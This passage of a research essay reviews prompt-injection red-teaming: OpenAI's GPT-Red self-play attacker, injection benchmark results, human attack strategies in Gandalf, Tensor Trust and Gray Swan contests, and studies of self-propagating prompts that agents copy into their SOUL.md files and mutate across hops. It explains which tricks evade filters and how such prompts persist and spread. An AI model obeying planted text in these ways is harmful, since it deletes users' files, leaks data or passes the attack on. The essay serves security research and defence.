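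With GPT-Red, OpenAI trained attackers and defenders at the same time, a method called self-play. OpenAI's paper describes each round roughly as follows:

1. The training program picks a task, a defending model, a goal for the attacker and a place for the attack, such as the body of one email.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises. It then submits a final version.
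3. Automated checks reject any attack that changes something a real attacker couldn't reach. A rejected attack earns nothing.
4. The defender reads the final version. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack reaches its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
5. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Requiring the defender to finish the task matters, because it could otherwise earn rewards by ignoring everything it reads.

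In smaller experiments with this method, the attacker's success rate dipped when the defender learned to resist a strategy, and the attacker then switched to another. It used simple attacks early on, such as fake system messages, and more complex ones later, including "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks, which imitate the model's private reasoning so that the model mistakes the attacker's plan for its own. This back-and-forth fits the antivirus precedent, but OpenAI controlled both sides and could release the improved defender without releasing the attacker.

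An attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow set of tricks. When OpenAI used nine different defenders, the attacker learned to look for each one's weaknesses, and attacks that beat one often failed on another.

To compare GPT-Red with human red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), OpenAI recreated scenarios from a 2025 contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans. Part of this lead may come from GPT-Red's ability to test its drafts. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it was limited to a single attack, and much better when it could query the target. OpenAI cautions that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't.

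GPT-Red also successfully attacked a real system, an AI agent running a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing on a simulation, it got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. The success rate of Fake Chain-of-Thought attacks fell from more than 95% on GPT-5.1 to less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 directly in the contest scenarios, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. None of the human attacks from the contest worked on the new model, apart from one that the automated grader had scored wrongly.

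GPT-5.6 did less well against attacks that OpenAI had kept out of its training. In one test, OpenAI trained it on the less successful half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the more successful half. In others, OpenAI left out whole datasets or all agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. The attacks were unusually strong, so the failure rates overstate the risk from an ordinary injection, but they show that the model's resistance only partly carried over to attacks it hadn't trained on.

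### Attacks from outside the company

OpenAI continued the same training with its next flagship model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the success rate of indirect injections, which reach the agent through outside material, fell from 3.77% per attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% on Astra. Direct injections, which come from the user, succeeded 0.01% of the time. Based on the scores in Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026), GPT-6 Sol, another model in the family, matched Astra on direct injections but failed on 2.87% of indirect ones.

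OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested models on attacks collected by Gray Swan, a security firm. These attacks test whether resistance carries over better than the companies' own attacks do, because they come from outside the companies' training programs. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5. According to TechFeed, Anthropic developed its test with Gray Swan and government institutes in Britain and the United States, and the test has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. OpenAI's test has 1,810 attacks. The table gives the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

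| Model | Anthropic's test | OpenAI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | – |

Only GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both columns, and its two scores differ by seven points, so Astra's 8.5% isn't directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%.

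The two lowest rows are the clearest evidence that a model can learn to resist one attacker without becoming much safer against others. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 was more robust than its predecessors on all of OpenAI's evaluations, but it barely improved on GPT-5.5 in Anthropic's test. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but OpenAI also measured a failure rate above 20% for GPT-5.6 Sol using Gray Swan's attacks.

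The ranking of models can also change with the attacks. In OpenAI's indirect tests, the two other versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, failed less often (3.32% and 2.94%) than Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). In Anthropic's test, Sol was the most robust of the three.

Astra's results are better evidence for adversarial training. Its failure rate was about 18 times lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's on OpenAI's internal attacks and about three times lower on Gray Swan's. Other changes to the model may explain some of the gain on Gray Swan's attacks, but that gain suggests that at least part of the resistance carries over to attacks by other people.

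Both Gray Swan tests replay a fixed set of attacks that nobody adapted to Opus 5 or Astra. Gemini 2.5 also looked robust until Google searched for new attacks against it. Kurakin and colleagues' agent swarm adapted its attacks to a more recent Google model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, and rarely succeeded, but it had only 25 queries per scenario.

Anthropic also reports that no attack on its browser agent succeeded with Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if these scenarios were a random sample of real ones, zero successes in 129 would be consistent with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of real scenarios.

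Results are hard to compare over several years because companies replace tests once their models do well on them. TechFeed reports that Anthropic retired its previous benchmark when Claude models had nearly reached the top score, and OpenAI dropped two of its tests for the same reason. A near-perfect score may therefore mean that a test has become too easy, and a model that fails more often on the replacement hasn't necessarily become weaker.

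### Small failure rates and many attempts

If an attacker made 1,000 independent attempts at GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.05% failure rate on direct injections, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^1000 ≈ 39%

At the 3.77% rate for indirect injections, about 38 of every 1,000 attempts would succeed on average. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* makes a similar point about large numbers of attempts.

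Real attempts aren't independent, as the results for Claude Opus 4.5 showed, because they often share the same target, task and defenses. VentureBeat reports from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment failed. Without added safeguards, attacks on an agent that used a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt but only 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts.

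Dependence between attempts can also help attackers, because an attacker who learns from each failure should do better than one who makes unrelated guesses. This is why GPT-Red tries out its drafts. For a self-propagating prompt, the most important dependence is between hosts, because many run the same model and receive the same text.

The success rate of the best single text, which Shi and colleagues measured, is more informative about whether a prompt could spread than an average over many texts. Suppose 2,000 different attacks have an average success rate of 0.05%. If each attack has a 0.05% chance on every host, an infected host would have to reach more than 2,000 others to keep R above 1. But if one attack works on every host and the other 1,999 never work, an attacker who found the working one through private testing could start an outbreak in which each infected host needed to reach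 only two others. Real attacks probably fall somewhere between these extremes.

### How each release changes which prompts survive

Google's results show how a new model could affect prompts already in circulation. The attacks stole data and did not copy themselves, but suppose a self-propagating prompt had the same success rates and each infected host contacted three others. The average number of hosts each one infects (R) would fall from about 2.8 on the old model, where 92% of attacks succeeded, to 0.54 on the new one, where 18% did. If hosts switch gradually and mix evenly, the prompt starts to die out once about 79% of them run the new model.

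An author who then finds a text that works 94.6% of the time can start again with an R of about 2.8. Frequent new releases therefore favor prompts whose authors keep rewriting them. A prompt that relies on changes in transit would need a suitable variant to appear before too many hosts have switched to the new model. The 18% figure is an average over many texts. If a few of them worked much more often than the rest, the new model would stop most variants, but those few could still spread.

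Training also changes which kind of attack works. In the calendar tests, it cut the success rate of random-token attacks from 98.6% to zero, but that of TAP's natural-language attacks by only about five percentage points. Perplexity filters are also weak against natural-language attacks, so in this case training and filtering would favor the same variants.

Shi and colleagues expect that adding outside defenses to a trained model will push attackers toward methods that take more resources or are easier to detect. Fake Chain-of-Thought attacks may be an example. They imitate a model's private reasoning, which would be out of place in most emails, so a filter might detect them even if they work on the model. Training favors text that the model treats as trustworthy, which doesn't always look harmless.

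Old prompts can keep spreading wherever people still use older or weaker models. Attacks saved from GPT-Red's training succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones. Current models also differ, with GPT-6 Sol failing on indirect injections more than 13 times as often as Astra. An attacker could keep a prompt spreading among hosts that run weaker models while testing new versions against stronger ones.

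GPT-Red's training also covers only part of what a self-propagating prompt can do. Its goals for indirect injections included stealing data, running untrusted code and deleting files, and Cross reports that OpenAI's red team has found self-replicating injections too. But GPT-Red could change only a single tool response or a set of ordinary files, not the file that holds an agent's standing instructions. The prompts in *AgentWorm* persisted by altering that file. Resistance to planted text might keep such a prompt out of the file, but OpenAI's tests don't measure how a model behaves once the prompt is among its trusted instructions.

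## How human attackers change strategy as defenses harden

Programs wrote most of the attacks in these tests, but there are also detailed records of people's methods from online games and contests, where players try to trick a language model, see what happens and try again. Some of these games have levels with progressively stronger defenses, so they are the best available evidence on what people do when a method stops working.

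### A game with randomly assigned defenses

In Gandalf, a public game run by the security company Lakera, players try to extract a password from a chatbot's hidden instructions. Entering the right password moves them up a level. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a special version of the game that ran for five weeks in late 2024 and drew 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players.

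Level A has no defense, and level B adds a short instruction not to reveal the password. The three middle levels each modify level B. C1 adds a word filter. C2 adds a second call to the same model, which judges whether the player has extracted the password. C3 replaces the short instruction with a long one that describes common tricks. Level D combines all of these defenses.

The game randomly assigned each player to one of three OpenAI models and one of three tasks: an open-ended chatbot, a summarizer, or a chatbot allowed to discuss only wizards. It also shuffled the order of the three middle levels so that none of them consistently got more practiced players. Levels A, B and D always came in the same order, so practice could affect comparisons involving them.

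The table gives results for the open-ended chatbot running GPT-4. The third column counts only players who succeeded. The last two columns show how often each defense refused a harmless request.

| Level | Sessions that failed | Prompts per successful player | Ordinary requests refused | Borderline requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no defense | 11% | 1.4 | – | – |
| B: short instruction | 20% | 4.7 | 0.3% | 1.8% |
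| C1: word filter | 43% | 16.4 | 3.4% | 26.3% |
| C2: second model | 39% | 13.9 | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| C3: long instruction | 93% | 33.9 | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| D: all combined | 78% | 86.6 | 1.9% | 26.3% |

The ordinary requests were 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The researchers also wrote 60 borderline requests, designed to look suspicious, such as a request to spell a phrase backwards for a treasure hunt. The word filter caused most of the false alarms. With the weaker GPT-3.5, level D refused 11% of ordinary requests and 42% of borderline ones.

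The long instruction rarely made GPT-4 refuse harmless requests, but it affected answers less visibly, making the typical one about 15% shorter than with no defense. Drawbacks like these give companies a reason to choose lenient settings. If only some do, a circulating prompt will meet a mix of strict and lenient filters, which is the condition under which small steps toward evasion help it.

### Which tricks worked against which defense

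Pfister and colleagues sorted the prompts into nine types. In direct requests, the player asks for the password outright, and in indirect requests, the player asks without naming it. In partial requests, the player asks for a hint, a rhyme or a single letter. Context overrides tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions, and persuasion offers a reason to comply, such as an emergency. In the other four types, the player writes in another language, disguises the request, asks for a disguised answer, or asks for a story or poem that gives the password away.

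The researchers labeled 100 to 200 prompts for each type, focusing on those where a simple classifier's predictions were least certain, and used the classifier to label the rest. A prompt could belong to several types. They then estimated how often each type would succeed if players used it against a random mix of models and levels. They excluded level D because it had too little data. The estimates measure how well each type worked, not how often players chose it.

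On the open-ended and wizard chatbots, partial requests, indirect requests and fiction were among the most successful types of attack. Each exploits a gap in a particular defense. The word filter blocks any message containing "password" or "secret" and any answer containing the password, so a player can avoid the banned words and ask for the answer in code or in another language. The second model checks whether the player has extracted the password, which is unclear when the player has only a rhyme or a single letter.

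Encoding also worked in a contest where teams built the defenses. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) includes an attack on the second-placed defense that got the model to work out the output of a program that turned the secret's characters into numbers.

Context overrides succeeded about half the time on the summarizer, but about a fifth of the time on the open-ended chatbot. A chatbot already treats the player's message as a request, so telling it to forget its instructions adds little. With a summarizer, the attacker first has to get the model to follow the message instead of just summarizing it. Self-propagating prompts also arrive as material to read, in emails and files, so the move from blunt commands to subtle requests in chatbot games may be a poor guide to how they would change.

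The three middle defenses also caught different attacks. The researchers took the last prompt from each session, removed those that level B blocked, and ran the rest against all three defenses. Only 14.5% failed against all three. A player who moves from one middle level to another therefore often needs a new attack, even if the next level is no stronger.

### Waves of strategies in earlier games

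*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) describes an earlier contest with more than 2,800 participants and over 600,000 prompts. The organizers gave a model a task, such as writing a story, and contestants tried to make it print a target phrase instead. The resulting taxonomy classifies prompts by the trick they use, an approach Pfister and colleagues followed.

In Tensor Trust, a 2023 game, players write both attacks and defenses. Each player has an imaginary bank account and writes instructions telling a model to say "access granted" only when someone enters a secret code. Other players submit text that the game inserts between those instructions. If the model grants access, the attacker takes part of the defender's balance. Otherwise, the defender earns a small reward.

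Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (2023) released 126,808 attacks and 46,457 defenses from the game *Tensor Trust*. They statistically grouped 3,912 successful attacks by vocabulary, found 16 strategies, and counted each strategy's use by week. At first most players simply asked for access. Later they adopted a role-play in which the model becomes a talking door with a new access code, then began adding a rare token that made the model ignore the defender's instructions.

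Asking directly was still the most common strategy among the 3,912 successful attacks, with 374, followed by blocks of repeated characters, with 304. These counts are rough, but they suggest that attackers added newer strategies without abandoning the old ones. A simple attack keeps working as long as some accounts have weak defenses.

The game's rules also encouraged players to vary their attacks. The designers noticed that leading players were reusing the same attacks on weakly defended accounts, so they divided accounts into three ranks. Anyone attacking a lower-ranked account had to follow a restriction, such as using no vowels. Some of the change in strategy may therefore reflect these restrictions rather than better defenses.

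### Contests against agents

Later contests used agents, which can do more harm than a chatbot. Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, collected 194,331 distinct attacks through a game with ten simulated applications, each with three levels. The second level has longer instructions and, where relevant, more harmless data around the attack. The third uses the first level's instructions and adds a model that judges the result. The levels don't form a single scale of difficulty, because a trick that fails at the second may work again at the third.

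The largest record of people planting text for agents to read comes from a three-week contest on Gray Swan's platform. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. Contestants succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

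The researchers had language models label each attempt with one or more of 27 strategies. The most successful strategy was imitating a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's automated attacker also discovered. It worked 4.3% of the time, barely ahead of telling the agent to stop thinking about safety (4.1%) and offering rewards or threatening punishment (4.0%). Most of the models had reasoning switched off, so the ranking could differ for models that reason before they act.

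No strategy was best everywhere. The researchers listed the three most successful strategies for each type of agent (those that use software tools, write code or operate a screen), and only one strategy appeared on more than one list. The best strategies also varied by model. Fake formatting and delimiters were among the best against the GPT and Claude models, while open models had other weak points.

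Some attacks worked across many scenarios and models. A set of 63 nearly identical attacks, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Another test reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, succeeded on Opus 4.5.

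The attacks that beat the most resistant model in the contest also worked on the others, which counts against the idea that a prompt has to give up effectiveness on weak hosts to succeed on strong ones. In the two-variant model of spread, by contrast, the evasive variant spread less well where there was no filter. But 44 is a small number, and contestants could adapt a text that already worked on one model for use on another. The attacks also didn't have to copy themselves, and the contest tested the models' own resistance rather than separate filters.

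### Learning, dropping out and copying

A strategy can become more common as defenses get stronger because players learn, weaker players drop out, or players copy texts that work, so the increase alone doesn't show that attackers have adapted to the defenses.

Dropping out can produce a large shift in the mix of methods even if no player changes method. Suppose 100 players start a game, and 70 give the model commands while 30 ask for hints. If 10% of the first group and 60% of the second pass the first level, 7 and 18 players move on, so the share asking for hints rises from 30% to 72%.

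Gandalf shows how strong this effect can be. On the wizard chatbot running GPT-4o-mini, 73% of sessions failed at level B but only 41% failed at C1, which has the same instruction plus a filter. The filter can't have made the password easier to extract, so the rate probably fell because only players who had already beaten level B went on to C1. Likewise, GPT-4's failure rate was lower at level D than at C3 because the few players who got that far were skilled. Only 0.7% of players on the open-ended chatbot beat level D.

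Many players also drop out of shorter contests. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day event with 217 active players and 11 challenges. About 98% of the players solved the introductory challenge, and about 34% solved the last, which had several layers of defense.

Researchers would have to follow the same players from level to level to measure learning. Pfister and colleagues' comparison of attack types combines the final prompts of different players, so it can't distinguish learning from players dropping out. The agent contest gives only weak evidence of learning. Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so contestants as a group didn't become much more efficient. The success rate against a few models jumped partway through, possibly because someone found an effective text and began reusing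 it.

Attacks can change because people learn to write different ones, because some people drop out, or because people copy existing text. Only copying resembles inheritance, since it passes on the text itself. But repeated use of a text isn't always copying between people. One contestant wrote all 63 of the simulation attacks, and three of the four other widely successful groups each came from a single person.

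Tensor Trust offers better evidence of copying because it shows players the full text of every attack on their account. The designers intended this to help players repair their defenses, but players also combined pieces of successful attacks with their own. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) measured this in *What Victims Take Away*, using a later release of the data with 563,349 attack records over eight months.

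Players sent 10.0% of the attacks that had beaten them to someone else within a week. The rate was 0.72% for attacks that had failed against them and only 0.03% for comparison texts. The comparison texts, up to five for each attack a player received, were ones that other people were sending to similar accounts at the same time but that never reached that player. Players also rarely used other texts by the same attacker that they hadn't received, so private contact between players is an unlikely explanation for the reuse.

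Players judged an attack by whether it won them anything. In some failed attacks, the model's reply began with "access granted" but continued with other words, so the attacker won nothing. Most of these replies looked like successes to an independent reader, but players reused such attacks only 1.0% of the time.

Copied texts made up 8.9% of the attacks in the analysis but 23.2% of the successful ones. Copied texts succeeded 16.4% of the time, compared with 4.1% for texts the attacker was the first to use. Another 14.8% of successes came from texts that closely resembled one the attacker had received.

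All three conditions for selection were therefore present: attack texts differed, copies kept the wording, and successful attacks were copied more. New variants also kept appearing, since players who had lost to an attack were more likely to write a new version of it than players who had fended one off. Among players who returned within a week of losing to an attack, 78% had changed their defense by then. The success rate of similar attacks against players who made a change later fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to other defenders. An attack that stopped working on one account could still spread among the others.

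However, victims copied texts too rarely to sustain most of them. In 3,896 cases, a player first used a text after receiving it, and in 18% of these the sender had also received it from someone else. This share is roughly the average number of others that each player who picked up a text this way led to do the same. At about 0.18, it was far below the 1 needed for a text to keep spreading without its original users. Texts varied widely, though, and 38 of the 131 players who received one popular text went on to use it. The longest chain passed through seven players.

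People did all of this copying, and most of them were already attacking others. Losing to an attack raised a player's chance of reusing it by 0.4 percentage points among players who had made no attacks in the previous week, and by 17.4 points among those who had made at least 50. Tensor Trust therefore shows selection among texts that attackers choose to pass on, but it doesn't show that a language model would copy the same texts or favor the ones that get past a filter.

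### Points, feedback and free retries

A contest's scoring affects what players write, because they are trying to win. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran against published defenses, each challenge carried a $200 prize for the shortest successful prompt, which a rival could take by finding a shorter one. Being short gives a self-propagating prompt no advantage unless length affects how well it spreads.

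Players also know a lot about their target. Gandalf's players get a hint about the defense on each level. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, participants saw the earlier conversation, knew exactly which action they needed the agent to take, and could read its response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. The researchers therefore regard the contest's success rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks of this kind.

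Some contests let attackers exchange several messages with the assistant. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a report on an earlier Gray Swan contest, shows a person leading an assistant to disclose another patient's medical records this way. An attacker in a conversation can split a request into harmless-looking parts and adjust each part to the last reply. Someone writing a self-propagating prompt has to put the whole attack into the text beforehand.

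Being able to retry without penalty may help attackers most. Successful Gandalf players needed an average of about 34 prompts to beat the long instruction on the open-ended GPT-4 chatbot. Pfister and colleagues estimated that ending a session after the combined defense had flagged three prompts would have stopped 75% of the successful attacks whose final prompt none of the middle defenses caught. It would also lock out some legitimate users. The rule works by counting one person's failures, but a self-propagating prompt reaches each new host without a history, so the rule would do little against it unless hosts shared their records.

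## Whether self-propagating prompts change as they are copied

In Tensor Trust, people decided which attacks to copy. For self-propagating prompts to evolve without authors, language models must copy the text, sometimes change it, and pass on the changes. The most direct evidence on whether they do comes from *Mind Viruses*, in which Papadopoulos and colleagues followed prompts from agent to agent for up to 20 hops. These prompts spread mainly by persuasion. An agent adopts the idea or habit described in a message, then tries to convince the next agent.

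### Two ways to watch a prompt spread

In the first setting, six coding agents worked on a shared project for 30 turns each. One started with the self-propagating prompt in its system prompt (its standing instructions) and could only message the others. The prompts promoted the welfare of whales or of AI systems, which the researchers counted as harmless, or the supremacy of AI or of a particular country, which they counted as harmful. At the end, each agent learned that its context was about to be wiped and had one last turn to write in its memory file. Another model scored the file from 0 to 3 for how strongly it advocated the idea, and only a 3 counted as an infection.

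The first agent did much of the spreading in this setting. When it could reach only one other agent, which could then reach the rest, most prompts failed at the second hop. The setting therefore provides little evidence about what happens to a text over many rounds of copying.

The second setting, the virus chain, removes the first agent's influence. Two agents meet, take ten turns each and can exchange messages. The researchers then wipe the conversation, so an infected agent has only its files when it meets a new agent. One of these files, SOUL.md, holds the agent's personality and goals, and the software inserts it into the system prompt every time the agent wakes. (OpenClaw, a popular program for running autonomous agents, does the same.) If an agent saves a self-propagating prompt in this file, the prompt becomes part of its instructions the next time it wakes.

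Each hop has a fixed number of meetings, divided evenly among the agents infected at the previous hop. The fraction of meetings that produce a new infection estimates the chance that a single meeting passes the prompt on.

For the virus chain, Papadopoulos and colleagues also made prompts that carry one of four actions instead of a belief: creating a file that advertises a cryptocurrency, secretly changing a programming tool so that it marks the user's files, deleting the user's files, or running an installation script from an unknown source. The first agent infected 61% of the agents it met. Of the agents infected after that, 88% had saved the prompt in SOUL.md, and they infected 55% of the agents they met. The other 12% had saved it elsewhere and infected only 17%, mostly because they never tried to pass it on. On average, these later agents infected about 50% of the agents they met, so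 R would stay at 1 if each infected agent met slightly fewer than two others.

### How the researchers bred the prompts

The researchers bred most of these prompts with the help of a language model, Kimi K2.5, and none arose by being copied between agents. Breeding shows which prompts a search can find. Prompts change in transit only when agents pass a finished prompt down the chain.

For the virus chain, the search started with nine candidates and tested each on two-hop chains. For prompts that carry an action, the score had three parts:

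- **Spread** (0 to 1). Whether an infected agent tries to pass the prompt on.
- **Infection** (0 to 2). Whether the next agent saves it, with the highest score for saving it in SOUL.md.
- **Content** (0 to 1.5). Whether the next agent carries out the action.

The search scored the first agent only on spread, the second on all three parts, and the third on infection and content, for a maximum of 1 + 4.5 + 3.5 = 9. A prompt that fully infected the second agent but went no further would score 4.5. The search kept the three best candidates from each generation, penalizing those that were too alike. Kimi then wrote three new versions of each candidate after reading the full record of that candidate's most successful chain. A run usually lasted up to 14 generations.

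Each candidate had three tries, and only the best one counted. A prompt with a 50% chance of completing each hop has a 25% chance of completing two in a row, and about a 58% chance of doing so at least once in three tries. The researchers therefore retested promising candidates on five-hop chains, usually with 20 meetings per hop.

Many of the study's prompts were full of references to consciousness, resonance, protocols and network nodes, whatever idea they were supposed to promote. These themes came largely from Kimi, the model that wrote the prompts. Papadopoulos and colleagues found them just as often in prompts Kimi had only just written as in those that had been bred. Consciousness and persistence appeared in 96% of the new prompts and 99% of the successful bred ones, while references to a coming convergence fell from 50% to 14%. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Authored Study Finds AI 'Mind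 Viruses' That Spread Between Agents* instead describes the content as drifting toward certain themes as it propagated, and suggests that those themes may be more transmissible.

They may still help some prompts spread. When the researchers had a model rewrite the prompts without them, the harmful ideologies usually spread less well, but the action prompts did not consistently do worse.

### Beliefs dissolve while the copying continues

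Papadopoulos and colleagues first ran the belief prompts from the coding experiment through the virus chain. They counted an agent as infected if its files held anything it was likely to pass on, even if the original belief had disappeared. To measure the belief separately, they asked infected agents questions designed to bring it out and scored the answers from 0 to 2.

Two of the six prompts, for AI supremacy and German dominance, failed to infect even the next agent. The whale prompt had trouble spreading past a few hops. The other three lasted all ten hops, but their belief scores were low and tended to fall. The researchers then evolved new prompts in the virus chain, rewarding those that kept their message. Some kept most of it for ten hops, while others that had scored well across two hops lost it across ten.

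The infection rate did not fall along with the belief score. One prompt began as an argument for AI rights and ended as an invitation to join a chain of minds that take one another seriously, and it no longer included a position on rights. Another began with the claim that agents depended on American technology, which by a late hop had become a claim that they depended on Linux and a common type of processor.

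The prompts changed partly because many agents added the new text to their existing instructions instead of replacing them. Agents began with OpenClaw's default SOUL.md, which contains instructions to be helpful and resourceful. One AI-supremacy prompt gained wording from this file about being resourceful and direct, and its later carriers offered to write monitoring scripts. The prompts also changed because agents summarized the message in their own words, often turning it into something they found easier to accept.

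A prompt that has lost its message no longer serves the attacker's purpose, but it can keep circulating and taking up space in agents' files. It also provides less evidence of what its author wanted.

### Why breeding favored exact copies

The search produced prompts that stopped the drift by including an instruction for each host to copy the text word for word. Papadopoulos and colleagues compare these prompts to quines, computer programs that print their own source code. Gemini 3 Flash often overwrote SOUL.md with the whole text when instructed to. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so less readily with belief prompts, so the successful prompts for Haiku had it save the text in separate files and share those. All four action prompts also included instructions for exact copying, and their infection rates stayed roughly level after a small drop at the second hop.

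Exact copying keeps a prompt working, but it also makes the prompt easy to recognize. Once a filter maker has one copy, they can use any distinctive sentence in it as a signature, as with the first file viruses. None of the hosts in the search had a filter, so being recognizable did not lower a prompt's score. If some hosts had blocked known sentences, the same scoring would have penalized exact copies.

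Two of the prompts from the coding experiment, the ones for whales and AI welfare, instead asked each agent to pass the idea on in its own words. A filter would then have no fixed sentence to look for, but a paraphrase can lose the belief, the request to pass it on, or both. In the virus chain, the whale prompt soon died out, and the AI welfare prompt lasted ten hops with a weakened message. The wording may not be the only reason, since the researchers had bred both prompts for a setting in which they did not have to survive in files.

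A prompt could also combine the two approaches by keeping a short copy instruction fixed and letting the rest vary. Filter makers would then look for the fixed part, as scanner makers looked for Cascade's decryptor.

### Twenty hops without an author

Even prompts that demanded exact copies sometimes changed. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested whether these changes could improve a prompt by running the four action prompts for 20 hops, with 20 meetings per hop. They wiped every file except SOUL.md between hops, so they had only one text to compare. To measure how much a text had changed, they calculated the share of its short sequences (6-grams) that also occurred in the original.

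All four prompts reached the 20th hop, but they changed in different ways:

- **The installation script.** Most surviving copies kept only part of the original text.
- **The cryptocurrency advertisement.** The copies split into two groups. One moved far from the original, and the other changed gradually.
- **The altered programming tool and the file deletion.** Changed copies appeared but soon died out, and most survivors were identical to the original.

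The researchers then sorted the texts from the 20th hop into strains and tested each in 50 new meetings. Some strains of the advertisement and the installation script infected more agents than the originals did. In one successful change, an agent credited the text to a named colleague, which made it look more legitimate. In others, agents added their names to a list of carriers, wrote a section explaining why the tradition was worth continuing, or turned an order to act immediately into a conditional suggestion.

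These chains met all three conditions for selection without an author directing the changes: the texts varied, later copies kept the alterations, and some altered versions infected more agents. The Morris II experiment could not have detected such an improvement because it counted every altered copy over its 20 hops as a failure. The chains are a clear counterexample to the claim that only people produce new variants, although people and a search program wrote the original texts.

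The evidence for improvement is still weak. With 50 meetings and an infection rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so two strains could differ by almost 20 points by chance. Testing several strains makes it more likely that one will look better by luck. With only 20 meetings at each hop, a strain could also become common by chance, so the retest is better evidence that the changes helped. Forcing every infection through SOUL.md made the chain less realistic, because a change that led agents to save the text elsewhere could not be passed on.

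None of the hosts in these chains had a filter or a warning, so the changes helped the prompts persuade agents, not evade a defense. Softer language might also make a strain look less suspicious to a detector, though the researchers did not test this. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused such prompts, it cited their urgency and appeals to authority as signs of manipulation.

The chains suggest that new wordings would arise often enough not to limit evasion. At least two of the four prompts changed substantially within 400 meetings. In the earlier model with two variants, an outbreak had about a 67% chance of recovering from a filter if one copy in 100,000 became evasive. If one copy in ten changed, only one in 10,000 of the changed copies would need to get past the filter and still work. Nobody has measured that fraction for a circulating prompt, and it would depend heavily on the filter.

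Some late copies of the advertisement also included a new section that allowed future agents to alter the text. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that this could have helped the prompt evolve. The Dark Avenger had to write an engine to make viruses vary, whereas an agent added this section on its own. The freedom to alter the text could increase or reduce evasion, since an agent could also use it to remove the copy instruction.

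### Faithful copying in other studies

How much a prompt changes depends partly on the model that copies it. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, sent self-propagating prompts through simulated teams in which one agent read an outside document and others planned, summarized, edited and wrote. They counted incomplete copies of the prompt as failures, which they called "deformed infection". GPT-4o had fewer of these failures than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Better models may make fewer accidental changes, so prompts would be inherited more reliably but vary less.

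Many of the successful alterations in the 20-hop chains look like deliberate edits rather than accidents, such as an added signature or explanation. A more capable agent could therefore still change the text to improve it, even if it were able to copy it perfectly.

Lee and Tiwari also designed part of their prompt to change as it is copied. The prompt carries a shared note to which each agent can add information, such as the data it has found, so successive copies can differ even when every agent follows the instructions exactly. The rest of the prompt stays the same, so this variation offers little protection from a filter that looks for the fixed part.

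A bad copy matters more when agents see only part of the message history. When every agent could read the full history, the prompt could get past an agent that had failed to repeat it. When agents saw only part of it, one failure stopped the spread, and the attack success rate was about 20% lower. Partial histories should therefore favor prompts that agents copy reliably.

In another experiment, agents in a simulated town talked in random pairs and stored memories of their conversations. A self-propagating prompt reached all ten agents in an average of 4.7 turns, and all 20 in a larger town in 6.3. The prompt manipulated the score that decided which memories an agent would recall. Without this manipulation, the number of infected agents soon fell to zero. This feature clearly determined whether the prompt kept spreading, but the researchers added it themselves and did not test whether it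 could arise through copying.

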